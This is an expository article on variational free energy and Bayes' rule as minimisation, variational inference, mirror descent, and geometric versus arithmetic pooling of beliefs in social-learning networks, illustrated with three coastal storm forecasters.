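# Variational Free Energy as a Common Objective for Individual Belief Updating and Social Learning

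## Beliefs, evidence and networks of agents

In mathematical models of social learning, the members of a group form opinions about an unknown fact from their own observations and from the opinions of the members they are in contact with. Economists use these models to study how views about a product or a policy spread, and engineers use much the same models to design networks of sensors or robots that must reach a decision without a central computer. Researchers call each member an agent, whether it is a person or a machine. Variational free energy is a score for an agent's candidate beliefs, and it is lower for beliefs that fit the evidence and stay close to what the agent believed before. A lone agent that picks the belief with the lowest score learns from its data exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. A common objective extends this minimisation to include the beliefs of other agents.

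### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Suppose Ana, a coastal forecaster, wants to know whether a storm will arrive by morning. She considers two hypotheses, storm and calm, and $\theta$ stands for either of them. Her belief is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, a set of non-negative numbers $q(\theta)$ that add up to 1. If she has no idea, $q(\text{storm}) = q(\text{calm}) = 0.5$. A belief contains more information than the decision it leads to. Matta, Bordignon and Sayed point out in *Social Learning* that the beliefs (0.55, 0.45) and (0.99, 0.01) lead to the same decision, but that the decision based on the second is far more reliable.

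To learn anything, Ana needs a likelihood $\ell(x|\theta)$, the probability that her model gives to an observation $x$ if $\theta$ is true. Every hour her barometer shows either falling or steady pressure. She reckons that it shows falling pressure with probability 0.8 if a storm is on its way and 0.3 if not. Her initial belief (the prior) times the likelihood gives a joint probability for hypothesis and observation together, which is her generative model. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new belief, the posterior:

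$$q_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{q(\theta)\,\ell(x|\theta)}{m(x)}, \qquad m(x) = \sum_{\theta'} q(\theta')\,\ell(x|\theta').$$

The first reading shows falling pressure. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for storm and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for calm. These products sum to $m(x)$ = 0.55, so Ana's belief in a storm rises to 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. The denominator $m(x)$ is the probability her model assigned to the reading before it arrived. It is the same for both hypotheses, so it only rescales the products. Computing it takes one addition here, but in a model with millions of parameters it is often the one term that nobody can compute.

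With 0.73 as her new prior, a second falling reading raises her belief to 0.88. She would have reached the same figure by processing both readings at once, provided they are independent given $\theta$. Her current belief therefore contains all the relevant information from past readings, and she can discard the readings themselves. This property of a lone Bayesian does not hold in groups.

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so the arithmetic is simpler in logarithms (natural ones throughout), where evidence adds. Each falling reading adds $\log(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$ to the log of the ratio $q(\text{storm})/q(\text{calm})$, and each steady reading subtracts about 1.25.

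### How far apart two distributions are

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D(p\|q) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log \frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the expected log ratio of $p$ to $q$ under $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

The KL divergence also measures how much evidence an observation provides on average. If a storm really is coming, Ana's log ratio rises by an average of 0.8 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 1.25 ≈ 0.53 per reading, which is the divergence of her storm likelihood from her calm likelihood. More generally, Matta and colleagues prove that, for a stream of independent observations, the belief in the true hypothesis tends to 1 with probability one if the divergences between the likelihoods under different hypotheses are all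 positive and finite and the prior gives every hypothesis some probability. If none of the hypotheses is exactly right, the belief settles on the one closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, as long as there is a single closest one. In their example, the data come from a bell curve with mean 0.6, while the agent considers only the means 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The divergences are 0.005, 0.080 and 0.405, and nearly all the probability ends up on 0.5.

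The divergence is not symmetric, so calling it a "distance" would be misleading. For $p$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $q$ = (0.9, 0.1), $D(p\|q)$ is about 0.51 and $D(q\|p)$ about 0.37. If $q$ is instead (1, 0), which represents certainty, $D(p\|q)$ is infinite while $D(q\|p)$ is only 0.69. The first distribution is treated as the truth. If the truth is an even chance, a belief that rules out one of the outcomes is an unlimited error, whereas an even-chance belief about something certain is only vague. The order of the arguments later determines which rule for merging several beliefs is best.

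### A network as a table of weights

Ana has two colleagues along the coast, Ben and Chloe. A network is a table of non-negative numbers $w_{ij}$, the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, and each agent's weights sum to 1:

| | Ana's belief | Ben's belief | Chloe's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Ben gives** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Chloe gives** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

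Agent $j$ is a neighbour of agent $i$ if $i$ gives $j$ a positive weight. Ana's only neighbour is Ben, so she never hears from Chloe directly. The diagonal entries $w_{ii}$ measure how much each agent relies on its own view. Attention need not run both ways. For example, readers may give great weight to a newspaper columnist who never hears their opinions. A network is strongly connected if information can travel from any agent to any other, directly or through intermediaries. The three forecasters form such a network; for example, what Chloe knows can reach Ana through Ben.

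### The problem the agents face

Each agent $i$ now has its own belief $q_i$, its own likelihood $\ell_i$ and its own stream of observations, and one agent's observations may not be enough to identify the true hypothesis. *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with seven agents in a ring, each of whom hears only from the next. There are eight hypotheses, one true and seven false. The first agent's observations can rule out only the first false hypothesis, the second agent's only the second, and so on. An agent using only its own observations could never distinguish the true hypothesis from the other six false ones, however long it observed, although the seven agents together have enough evidence to do so.

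Agents usually cannot pool their raw data, which would let a single Bayesian learner do all the inference. Matta and colleagues cite privacy and the size of many datasets as reasons. Jadbabaie and colleagues add that private observations are often personal experiences, which are hard to pass on, and that one agent may be unable to interpret another's. Beliefs are easier to exchange because they all refer to the same list of hypotheses, so in these models agents share only their current beliefs with their neighbours.

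Because of that restriction, agents lose any evidence that lies only in the relation between their data, as another example in the Jadbabaie paper shows. Two agents each see heads or tails. Under one hypothesis their results always match, and under the other they always differ. Each agent on its own sees a fair coin either way, so its belief never changes in response to the coin. Comparing one pair of raw observations would show which hypothesis is true, but the agents can't find out by exchanging beliefs, however long they continue.

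The goal also needs stating with some care, since there may be no hypothesis that matches everyone's observations. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2016), in *A Tutorial on Distributed (Non-Bayesian) Learning*, write $f_i$ for the distribution that agent $i$'s observations really follow and ask the group to find the hypothesis that minimises

$$\sum_i D\big(f_i \,\|\, \ell_i(\cdot|\theta)\big),$$

the total misfit over all agents. Nobody can compute this sum, as the $f_i$ are unknown and each agent sees samples from only one of them. A hypothesis can win even though it is no single agent's favourite.

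### Fully Bayesian and non-Bayesian learning

A fully Bayesian Ana would treat Ben's announced belief as evidence. She would infer what Ben must have seen, and what he must have heard from Chloe, to arrive at that number. This would require a model of his instruments, of Chloe's, and of who listens to whom. She would also have to remember every earlier announcement, and the calculation soon becomes too large for any agent. In non-Bayesian social learning, agents apply Bayes' rule to their own data but merge their neighbours' beliefs by a fixed rule. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, call the underlying assumption "imperfect recall", meaning that agents treat their neighbours' current beliefs as if they summed up everything those neighbours have observed. This would be true of a lone Bayesian's belief, but in a network the same observation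 can reach an agent by several routes and be counted more than once. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, nevertheless regard the assumption as the more realistic description of people, who rarely keep track of who told what to whom.

The history of such rules usually starts with the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 proposed a model with no new evidence in it at all. Each agent starts with a belief and then, round after round, replaces it with the weighted average of the beliefs it hears, its own included:

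$$q_{i,t+1}(\theta) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, q_{j,t}(\theta).$$

If Ana starts with a belief of 0.9 in a storm and Ben and Chloe start with 0.3, one round of averaging with the weights in the table gives 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, and a second gives 0.525, 0.45 and 0.375. From then on, the gaps halve each round, and all three beliefs approach 0.45. This is lower than 0.5, the plain average of the starting beliefs, because Ben, whom both of the others hear, counts for half of the outcome, and Ana and Chloe for a quarter each. These shares are the agents' eigenvector centralities $v_i$. They sum to 1 and satisfy $v_j = \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$, so an agent has influence to the extent that influential agents listen to it. Repeated averaging leads to agreement in any strongly connected network where at least one agent gives some weight to itself.

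A network can reach consensus on a wrong answer. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) let every agent start with one independent, noisy estimate of an unknown quantity and then average as DeGroot's agents do. They proved that, as such a society grows, everyone's opinion approaches the truth if and only if the most influential agent's share of the influence shrinks to zero. If one forecaster, like Ben, keeps half the influence however many others join, the error in his estimate never averages out. They also found that whether a society reaches the truth does not depend on how quickly it reaches consensus. A society of fixed size cannot be sure of the truth in this model, because it has only a fixed number of noisy estimates.

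Jadbabaie and colleagues removed that limit in 2012 by letting evidence keep arriving. In every period each agent makes a new private observation $x_{i,t+1}$, updates its own belief on it by Bayes' rule, and averages the result with the beliefs that its neighbours held in the period before:

$$q_{i,t+1} = w_{ii}\,\mathrm{Bayes}(q_{i,t};\, x_{i,t+1}) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, q_{j,t}.$$

If Ana's belief is 0.5 and she sees falling pressure, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.73. Averaging that equally with Ben's 0.3 lowers it to 0.51. A neighbour can therefore cancel almost all the effect of an agent's own evidence in a single period. If observations stop or are uninformative, the rule becomes DeGroot's.

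Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that, over many periods, every agent's belief in the true hypothesis still tends to 1 with probability one if four conditions hold: (1) the network is strongly connected; (2) every agent gives positive weight to its own updated belief; (3) at least one agent starts with a positive belief in the truth; and (4) for every false hypothesis, some agent's observations can distinguish it from the truth. The ring of seven agents meets the last condition, and all its members learn the truth, which none could learn alone. Influence, which was decisive for Jackson and Golub, no longer affects where beliefs end up. The group learns the truth even if its best-connected agents have the worst information, though the theorem gives no guarantee about how long this takes.

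Strong connectivity matters here. Suppose one agent can identify the truth from a single observation, but gives weight 0.5 to a neighbour who has no informative observations, gives no weight to others, and always assigns the truth probability 0.5. In each period, Bayes' rule takes the first agent to certainty, and averaging then pulls it back to 0.75. If it ignored its neighbour, it would remain certain after a single observation.

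The theorem supports the rule's long-run success but gives little reason to prefer it to other rules. Oukaci and colleagues show that beliefs still converge to the truth when every agent merges beliefs in its own way and changes its method over time, within certain limits and as long as the set of neighbours stays fixed. Convergence therefore does not justify choosing the weighted average, or any other particular way of merging. The 2012 rule also combines two different operations. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood and has a justification in probability theory, whereas the averaging step adds weighted probabilities and was chosen because it is simple and requires little of the agents. The two are connected through the prior, because an agent's blended belief in one period is the prior to which it applies Bayes' rule in the next. Neighbours therefore already influence how an agent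 learns from data. Bayes' rule is also the solution to a minimisation problem in which the prior appears explicitly, which raises the question of whether one quantity, minimised by each agent for itself, can govern both learning from data and learning from others.

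## Bayes' rule as the minimum of a free energy

Bayes' rule took Ana from her prior to her posterior by multiplication. She could also get there by a search: score every belief she might hold after the observation, and keep the one with the lowest score. From here on, $\pi$ stands for the prior, which leaves $q$ free to stand for any candidate belief. After an observation $x$, the variational free energy of $q$ is

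$$F(q) = \sum_\theta q(\theta) \log \frac{q(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)\,\ell(x|\theta)}.$$

The denominator is Ana's generative model, evaluated at what she actually observed.

### Three forms of one quantity

The logarithm of a ratio can be split up in several ways, and each gives a different reading of $F$. Separating $q$ from everything else gives energy minus entropy:

$$F(q) = \underbrace{\sum_\theta q(\theta)\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta)\,\ell(x|\theta)}}_{\text{energy}} - \underbrace{\sum_\theta q(\theta)\log\frac{1}{q(\theta)}}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

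The names come from physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones. Matta and colleagues date the principle of minimising free energy to the end of the 19th century. Here a hypothesis has low energy if its prior and its likelihood are both high. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For two hypotheses, it ranges from 0 (certainty) to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ (equal probabilities). Minimising energy alone would put all the probability on one hypothesis. Subtracting the entropy favours beliefs that keep some probability on the others.

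Grouping the prior with $q$ gives the second form:

$$F(q) = D(q\|\pi) - \sum_\theta q(\theta)\log \ell(x|\theta).$$

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) uses the common names for these terms, complexity and accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the prior, and accuracy is the expected log likelihood.

For the third form, write $q^*$ for the exact posterior. Bayes' rule says that $\pi(\theta)\,\ell(x|\theta) = m(x)\,q^*(\theta)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

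$$F(q) = D(q\|q^*) - \log m(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so minimising $F$ means minimising the divergence. The divergence is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the Bayesian posterior is the unique minimiser of $F$. The minimum value of $F$ is $-\log m(x)$, the surprise of the observation, which is zero if the observation had probability 1 under the model and grows as that probability falls. For any other belief, the free energy exceeds the surprise by that belief's divergence from the posterior.

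Suppose Ana has a wind vane as well as her barometer. The vane shows an onshore wind with probability 0.8 if a storm is coming and 0.4 if not. She starts from (0.5, 0.5) and sees an onshore wind. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.4 and 0.2, so $m(x)$ = 0.6 and the posterior is (2/3, 1/3). The table compares this belief with three others, where "misfit" means minus the accuracy.

| Belief (storm, calm) | Complexity | Misfit | $F$ | Divergence from posterior |
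|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.059 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 0.057 | 0.454 | 0.511 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | 0.362 | 0.555 | 0.044 |
| (1, 0) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.405 |

Moving from the prior to the posterior adds 0.057 of complexity and removes 0.116 of misfit, so $F$ falls. Going on to 0.8 would add another 0.136 of complexity and remove only 0.092 of misfit, so $F$ would rise. The surprise, $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.511$, is the same in every row because it depends only on the model and the reading. Ana can't reduce it by changing her belief after the observation, so the lowest she can bring $F$ is 0.511.

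The complexity term keeps Ana uncertain. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, point out that without it the minimiser would put all its probability on the best-fitting hypothesis. A single reading only twice as likely before a storm as in calm weather would then make her certain of a storm.

### Zellner's argument and its critics

In 1988 the econometrician Zellner, in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, set Bayes' rule aside and asked which rule for combining a prior and a likelihood would be the most efficient. He treated inference as a process with inputs and outputs. The prior and the likelihood go in, and the new belief $q$ and the probability of the data $m(x)$ come out. He measured the information in each of the four as the average of its logarithm under $q$. A good rule, he proposed, should conserve information, so that the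 outputs contain exactly as much as the inputs. The difference between the two is

$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q + \log m(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi + \log \ell] = F(q) + \log m(x) = D(q\|q^*).$$

Zellner's criterion is therefore the free energy plus a constant, so the same distribution minimises both. Its minimum is zero, which is why Zellner called Bayes' rule 100% efficient. If Ana ignored the wind vane and kept her prior, her inputs and outputs would differ by 0.059.

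The mathematics is older than Zellner's paper. Knoblauch and colleagues trace it to Csiszár and to Donsker and Varadhan, who published separately in 1975. In one of four comments printed with Zellner's article, Solomon Kullback, after whom the divergence is partly named, observed that the result follows at once from the fact that a divergence is never negative, so Zellner's longer proof was unnecessary. Zellner replied that he had kept the longer proof because it extends easily to other problems, such as weighting the prior and likelihood differently when they differ in quality.

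The other three comments were about what the result justifies. The physicist E. T. Jaynes welcomed it. He had long defended Bayes' rule as logically consistent, until a prominent opponent told him that consistency gives no reason to expect sensible conclusions. He hoped that more people would accept a rule that neither ignores information nor injects false information. José Bernardo did not see why an average log likelihood should measure information ("information about what?"). He preferred to treat the choice of a belief as a decision rewarded by a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting is the best policy. This approach also leads to Bayes' rule. Bruce Hill questioned whether this property is worth conserving. He thought analysts should be free to revise their models and priors after seeing the data, but should explain the source of any departure from the principle.

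Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) take the doubts about measurement further in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*. They argue that Bayes' rule is the unique winner because of how Zellner chose the number to be conserved. By his measure, every other rule loses information, even one that ends up closer to the truth. If the storm does arrive, a belief of (0.8, 0.2) would have served Ana better than (2/3, 1/3), yet it counts as a loss of 0.044. Even the word "loss" depends on a sign convention. Zellner originally defined $\Delta$ as output minus input, which means that all the other rules *add* information. Kullback wanted the signs reversed, in which case the same rules lose it. The criticism seems right, because $\Delta$ measures how faithfully an agent uses a given prior and likelihood, and an agent can do that perfectly with a bad model.

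A separate argument for the KL divergence needs no measure of information. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, recount it from work that Bissiri and colleagues published in 2016. Suppose an agent chooses its belief by minimising the expected loss on the data plus a penalty for departing from the prior. Suppose also that two pieces of data must lead to the same belief whether the agent processes them together or one after the other. Within a broad class of smooth divergences, only the KL divergence multiplied by a positive constant meets this requirement. The requirement does not determine the constant, which reappears below as a step size.

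### Searching a smaller family

The third form of $F$ identifies the minimum but can't be used to find it, because it contains the posterior. The first two forms need only the prior, the likelihood and the candidate. This is useful because $m(x)$ quickly becomes impractical to compute as models grow. De Vries gives the example of a small model with 80 parameters that can take ten values each, for which $m(x)$ is a sum of $10^{80}$ terms. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) describes a common statistical task, sorting $n$ observations into $K$ clusters with unknown centres, where the sum has one term for each of the $K^n$ possible assignments. With three clusters and 100 observations, that is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ terms.

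Switching to $F$ doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. An unrestricted belief about $10^{80}$ combinations consists of $10^{80}$ numbers, and no agent could search through all such beliefs. The remedy is to search only a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of manageable beliefs, such as all Gaussians, or all beliefs that treat the parameters as independent:

$$\hat q = \arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} F(q) = \arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} D(q\|q^*).$$

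The two minimisations agree because $F$ and the divergence differ by a constant. An agent can therefore find the member of $\mathcal{Q}$ closest to the posterior without knowing the posterior, although it does not find out how close that member is. This method is called variational inference, and $\hat q$ is the approximate posterior. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the exact posterior, the method returns it. Machine learning researchers usually maximise $-F$ instead, which they call the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

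The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior. Its estimates approach the exact values as sampling continues, but it is usually slower. Blei and colleagues would choose it for a small dataset that took 20 years to collect, and variational inference for fitting a model of text to a billion documents. They also warn against the popular shortcut of comparing models by their minimum free energy. The gap between $F$ and the surprise can differ between models, so the model with the lower $F$ may not be the one that made the data more probable.

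De Vries views that gap more favourably, as a measure of how demanding inference is, so that $F$ scores a model together with the method used for inference in it. A model that describes the world less well could then be the better choice in practice if inference in it is easier. This reading needs some care, because the gap measures how far the approximate belief is from the posterior, not how much time or energy the computation used.

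### Why the approximate belief is often too confident

The order of the arguments in $D(q\|q^*)$ matters because the divergence is an average under $q$. It is very large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Leaving out a region where the posterior has some probability increases it much less, since $q$ gives that region little weight. If $\mathcal{Q}$ can't match the posterior's shape, the best member tends to be a narrow belief that fits inside it.

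For example, suppose the posterior is a Gaussian over two parameters, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.9. The data have determined the sum of the parameters quite well, but not their individual values. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the mean-field family of Gaussians with independent parameters. The member with the lowest free energy has the right means, but it gives each parameter a variance of 0.19 instead of 1.

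Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, explain where such figures come from. For Gaussians, minimising $D(q\|q^*)$ gives each parameter the variance it would have if all the others were known, which here is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Minimising $D(q^*\|q)$ would recover the correct variance of 1, but it would make the joint belief too spread out and require averages under the posterior, which the agent does not have. Changing the divergence only changes which quantities are wrong. They prove that, if the parameters of the posterior are correlated, an independent approximation can match at most one of three things: the variances, the precisions (each $1/0.19$ in this Gaussian example) or the overall spread, measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix.

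*Bend to Mend* (2025) cites a theorem by Wang and Blei showing that, as observations accumulate, the mean-field belief approaches a Gaussian that still lacks the correlations and understates the variances.

But overconfidence about parameters need not carry over to predictions. In the example, the true variance is 0.2 for the sum of the parameters and 3.8 for their difference, while the independent approximation gives 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 for both. The approximate belief is therefore too cautious about the sum and far too confident about the difference. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression. If the prior is equally wide in every direction, the variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large under the mean-field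 belief as under the exact posterior. The excess arises because predictions for cases similar to the training data depend on the combinations of parameters that the data determine best. An agent with an approximate belief may therefore be underconfident on familiar cases and overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

### Bayes' rule as one step of mirror descent

Free energy also connects Bayes' rule to a general method of optimisation. A lone learner whose hypotheses may all be imperfect wants the one closest to $f$, the true distribution of the data. It therefore looks for the beliefs $q$ that minimise $\sum_\theta q(\theta)\,D(f\|\ell(\cdot|\theta))$, and the best $q$ puts all its probability on the closest hypothesis. The learner doesn't know $f$, so it replaces the average over $f$ with the value at the latest observation $x_t$. Dropping a term that does not involve $q$ leaves the loss $-\sum_\theta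 q(\theta)\log \ell(x_t|\theta)$, which is the misfit term of the free energy.

Ordinary gradient descent lowers a loss by taking a step in the steepest downhill direction. When $q$ must remain a probability distribution, this step minimises the loss plus $1/(2\gamma)$ times the squared distance from the previous belief, where $\gamma$ is the step size. Squared distance works badly for beliefs because the result can depend on the order of the evidence. With $\gamma = 1$, two onshore readings raise Ana's belief in a storm from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 1. An offshore reading, with likelihoods 0.2 and 0.6, then lowers it to 0.45. If the offshore reading comes first, she ends at 0.69. Bayes' rule gives 0.57 in either order.

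Stochastic mirror descent allows other measures of distance. With the KL divergence, each step is

$$q_t = \arg\min_q \Big\{ -\sum_\theta q(\theta)\log \ell(x_t|\theta) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\, D(q\|q_{t-1}) \Big\}.$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the expression in braces is $F$ with the previous belief as the prior, so the step is exactly Bayes' rule. In *Distributed Learning for Cooperative Inference*, Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2017) described this connection, which they had not found in earlier work, and used it to derive a learning rule for networks.

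For any other step size, multiply the expression by $\gamma$, which does not change the minimiser, and collect the logarithms:

$$\sum_\theta q(\theta)\log\frac{q(\theta)}{q_{t-1}(\theta)\,\ell(x_t|\theta)^\gamma}.$$

This is the definition of $F$ with $\ell^\gamma$ in place of $\ell$. The same argument as before gives

$$q_t(\theta) \propto q_{t-1}(\theta)\,\ell(x_t|\theta)^\gamma.$$

A step of size $\gamma$ therefore raises the likelihood to the power $\gamma$, which multiplies the log-likelihood by $\gamma$. One onshore reading moves Ana's belief from 0.5 to 0.59 if $\gamma = 0.5$, to 0.67 if $\gamma = 1$ and to 0.80 if $\gamma = 2$. Stochastic optimisation usually needs steps that shrink over time, but Matta and colleagues show that in this problem the belief settles on the closest hypothesis for any constant positive $\gamma$, as it does under Bayes' rule. Only $\gamma = 1$ also gives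 the Bayesian posterior at every step.

A related result holds when beliefs are restricted to a family of distributions. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) shows that, for a large class of standard distributions, a mirror-descent step is equivalent to a natural-gradient step, whose length depends on how much the belief changes rather than how much its parameters change. In conjugate models, where the posterior has the same form as the prior, one such step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the exact posterior from any starting point, according to *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025). Other models require many steps.

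### Giving the evidence a different weight

A $\gamma$ below 1 is useful when the likelihood overstates the evidence. If Ana has two wind vanes side by side that always agree, treating their readings as independent squares the likelihood, and $\gamma = 1/2$ corrects the error exactly. Most model errors are harder to correct. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), their usual symptom is that the posterior's intervals contain the best-fitting parameter value less often than they should. Lowering $\gamma$ widens the intervals, but in general no single value corrects them for every parameter.

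Sometimes the weighted update is still ordinary Bayesian inference under a different model. For Gaussian noise of known variance, raising the likelihood to the power $\gamma$ has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by $\gamma$, so $\gamma = 1/2$ describes an agent who thinks its instrument has twice the noise variance. More generally, *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) shows that an update that replaces the log likelihood with some other loss is Bayesian conditioning only if the loss is a negative log likelihood, up to its scale and a term that depends only on the data.

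Choosing $\gamma$ is the hard part because the coherence argument does not determine its value. In 2024 Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing it with a posterior predictive check, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard Gaussian linear model this check cannot distinguish between values of $\gamma$ at any sample size. In the example of the two wind vanes, we can set $\gamma$ because we know that both vanes stand in the same wind.

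## Merging neighbours' beliefs by minimising divergence

Free energy gave Ana a way to learn from her own instruments. Suppose now that Ben tells her he thinks a storm is 90% likely, while she considers it an even chance. She needs a single belief to carry forward, and she can again find it by scoring candidates. A natural score for a candidate $p$ is its weighted average divergence from the beliefs she is merging, her own included. Because her weights sum to 1, the terms in $\log p$ combine:

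$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,D(p\|q_j) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{\prod_j q_j(\theta)^{w_{ij}}}.$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the free energy, with a weighted product of beliefs in place of prior times likelihood, and the same argument finds its minimum. Let $Z_i$ be the sum of that product over all hypotheses, and $g_i$ the product divided by $Z_i$. Then

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,D(p\|q_j) = D(p\|g_i) - \log Z_i, \qquad g_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\prod_j q_j(\theta)^{w_{ij}}.$$

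Only the divergence depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = g_i$, so the best candidate is $g_i$. This way of merging beliefs is geometric pooling. *Information from coincidences* (2026) gives the same identity, in which the lowest possible score is $-\log Z_i$. That score is zero if the beliefs all agree and positive otherwise, so it measures how much the neighbours disagree.

With two hypotheses, the pool is quickest to compute from the odds, $q(\text{storm})/q(\text{calm})$. Ben's odds are 9 and Ana's are 1. With equal weights, the merged odds are $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$, which gives a storm probability of 0.75.

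Swapping the arguments of the divergence gives a different rule. If $a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j$ is the weighted average of the beliefs, then

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,D(q_j\|p) = D(a_i\|p) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,D(q_j\|a_i).$$

The last sum does not contain $p$, so the minimiser is $a_i$. This is arithmetic pooling, the rule DeGroot's agents use, and it gives Ana 0.70.

The two scores penalise different mistakes. Like the divergence of an approximate belief from the posterior, $D(p\|q_j)$ is large if $p$ puts probability where neighbour $j$ has almost none. $D(q_j\|p)$ is an average under the neighbour's belief, so it is large if $p$ gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that neighbour $j$ finds credible. Geometric pooling therefore favours hypotheses that all the neighbours find credible, while arithmetic pooling keeps any hypothesis that one of them finds credible. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues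 (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, connect arithmetic pooling with model averaging, since it gives the belief of someone who thinks that exactly one neighbour has the right model and that this is neighbour $j$ with probability $w_{ij}$.

The gap between 0.75 and 0.70 is small, but it widens as Ben becomes more certain. In the table, Ana stays at 0.5 and the weights are equal.

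| Ben's belief in a storm | Geometric pool | Arithmetic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.745 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.7495 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Ben needs about as much evidence to move from 0.99 to 0.999 as from 0.9 to 0.99. Geometric pooling works on the log scale, where evidence adds up, so the two moves shift the merged log odds by about the same amount. Under arithmetic pooling, the move to 0.999 raises the merged probability by less than half a percentage point.

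Nearly every pooling rule minimises something, so that property is a weak argument for choosing one. Koliander and colleagues show that minimising α-divergences gives a family of averages that includes both the arithmetic and geometric pools. Minimising squared distance also gives the arithmetic pool. One reason to prefer $D(p\|q_j)$ here is that the candidate $p$ comes first, as it does in the complexity term of the free energy, so the two can later be combined in one objective. Independent reasons have to come from how the rules behave.

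### The veto

In the last row of the table, Ben gives calm weather a probability of zero. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the geometric pool also rules out calm, even if Ana gives Ben a weight of only 0.001. Under arithmetic pooling with equal weights, calm keeps a probability of 0.25. Later observations cannot undo a zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. If everyone in a strongly connected network pools geometrically, they all eventually give that hypothesis a probability of zero. If one neighbour rules out calm and another rules out storm, the geometric pool is undefined because every hypothesis gets zero.

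Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015), in *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, point out that a Bayesian would also drop a hypothesis that a neighbour has ruled out. Doing so is sensible if the neighbour has proof, but harmful if the zero is a typing error or a lie. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never assigning probability zero to any of a finite set of possibilities. He called this Cromwell's rule, as Baccelli and Stewart (2020) recount in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule prevents permanent vetoes, but a very small probability can have almost the same effect. If Ben gives calm a probability of one in a trillion, Ana's merged odds on a storm are still about a million to one.

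### Gaussian beliefs

Many unknowns are quantities, such as the peak wind speed, and agents often describe them with Gaussian beliefs. Let neighbour $j$'s belief have mean $\mu_j$ and precision $\lambda_j$, which is 1 divided by the variance. Up to a constant, its logarithm is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_j(\theta-\mu_j)^2$. A weighted sum of such terms is again quadratic in $\theta$, so the geometric pool of Gaussians is Gaussian. Matching the coefficients of $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ gives its precision and mean:

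$$\lambda = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\lambda_j, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\lambda_j\,\mu_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\lambda_j}.$$

Suppose Ana expects a peak of 80 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, and Ben expects 60 with a standard deviation of 5. Their precisions are 0.01 and 0.04. With equal weights, the geometric pool has a mean of 64 and a precision of 0.025, which gives a standard deviation of 6.3. Ben's estimate counts four times as much as Ana's because it is four times as precise. The arithmetic pool has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12.7, which is larger than either forecaster's because it includes the disagreement between them. It is also a mixture of two Gaussians, so repeated pooling over a network would produce mixtures with more and more components.

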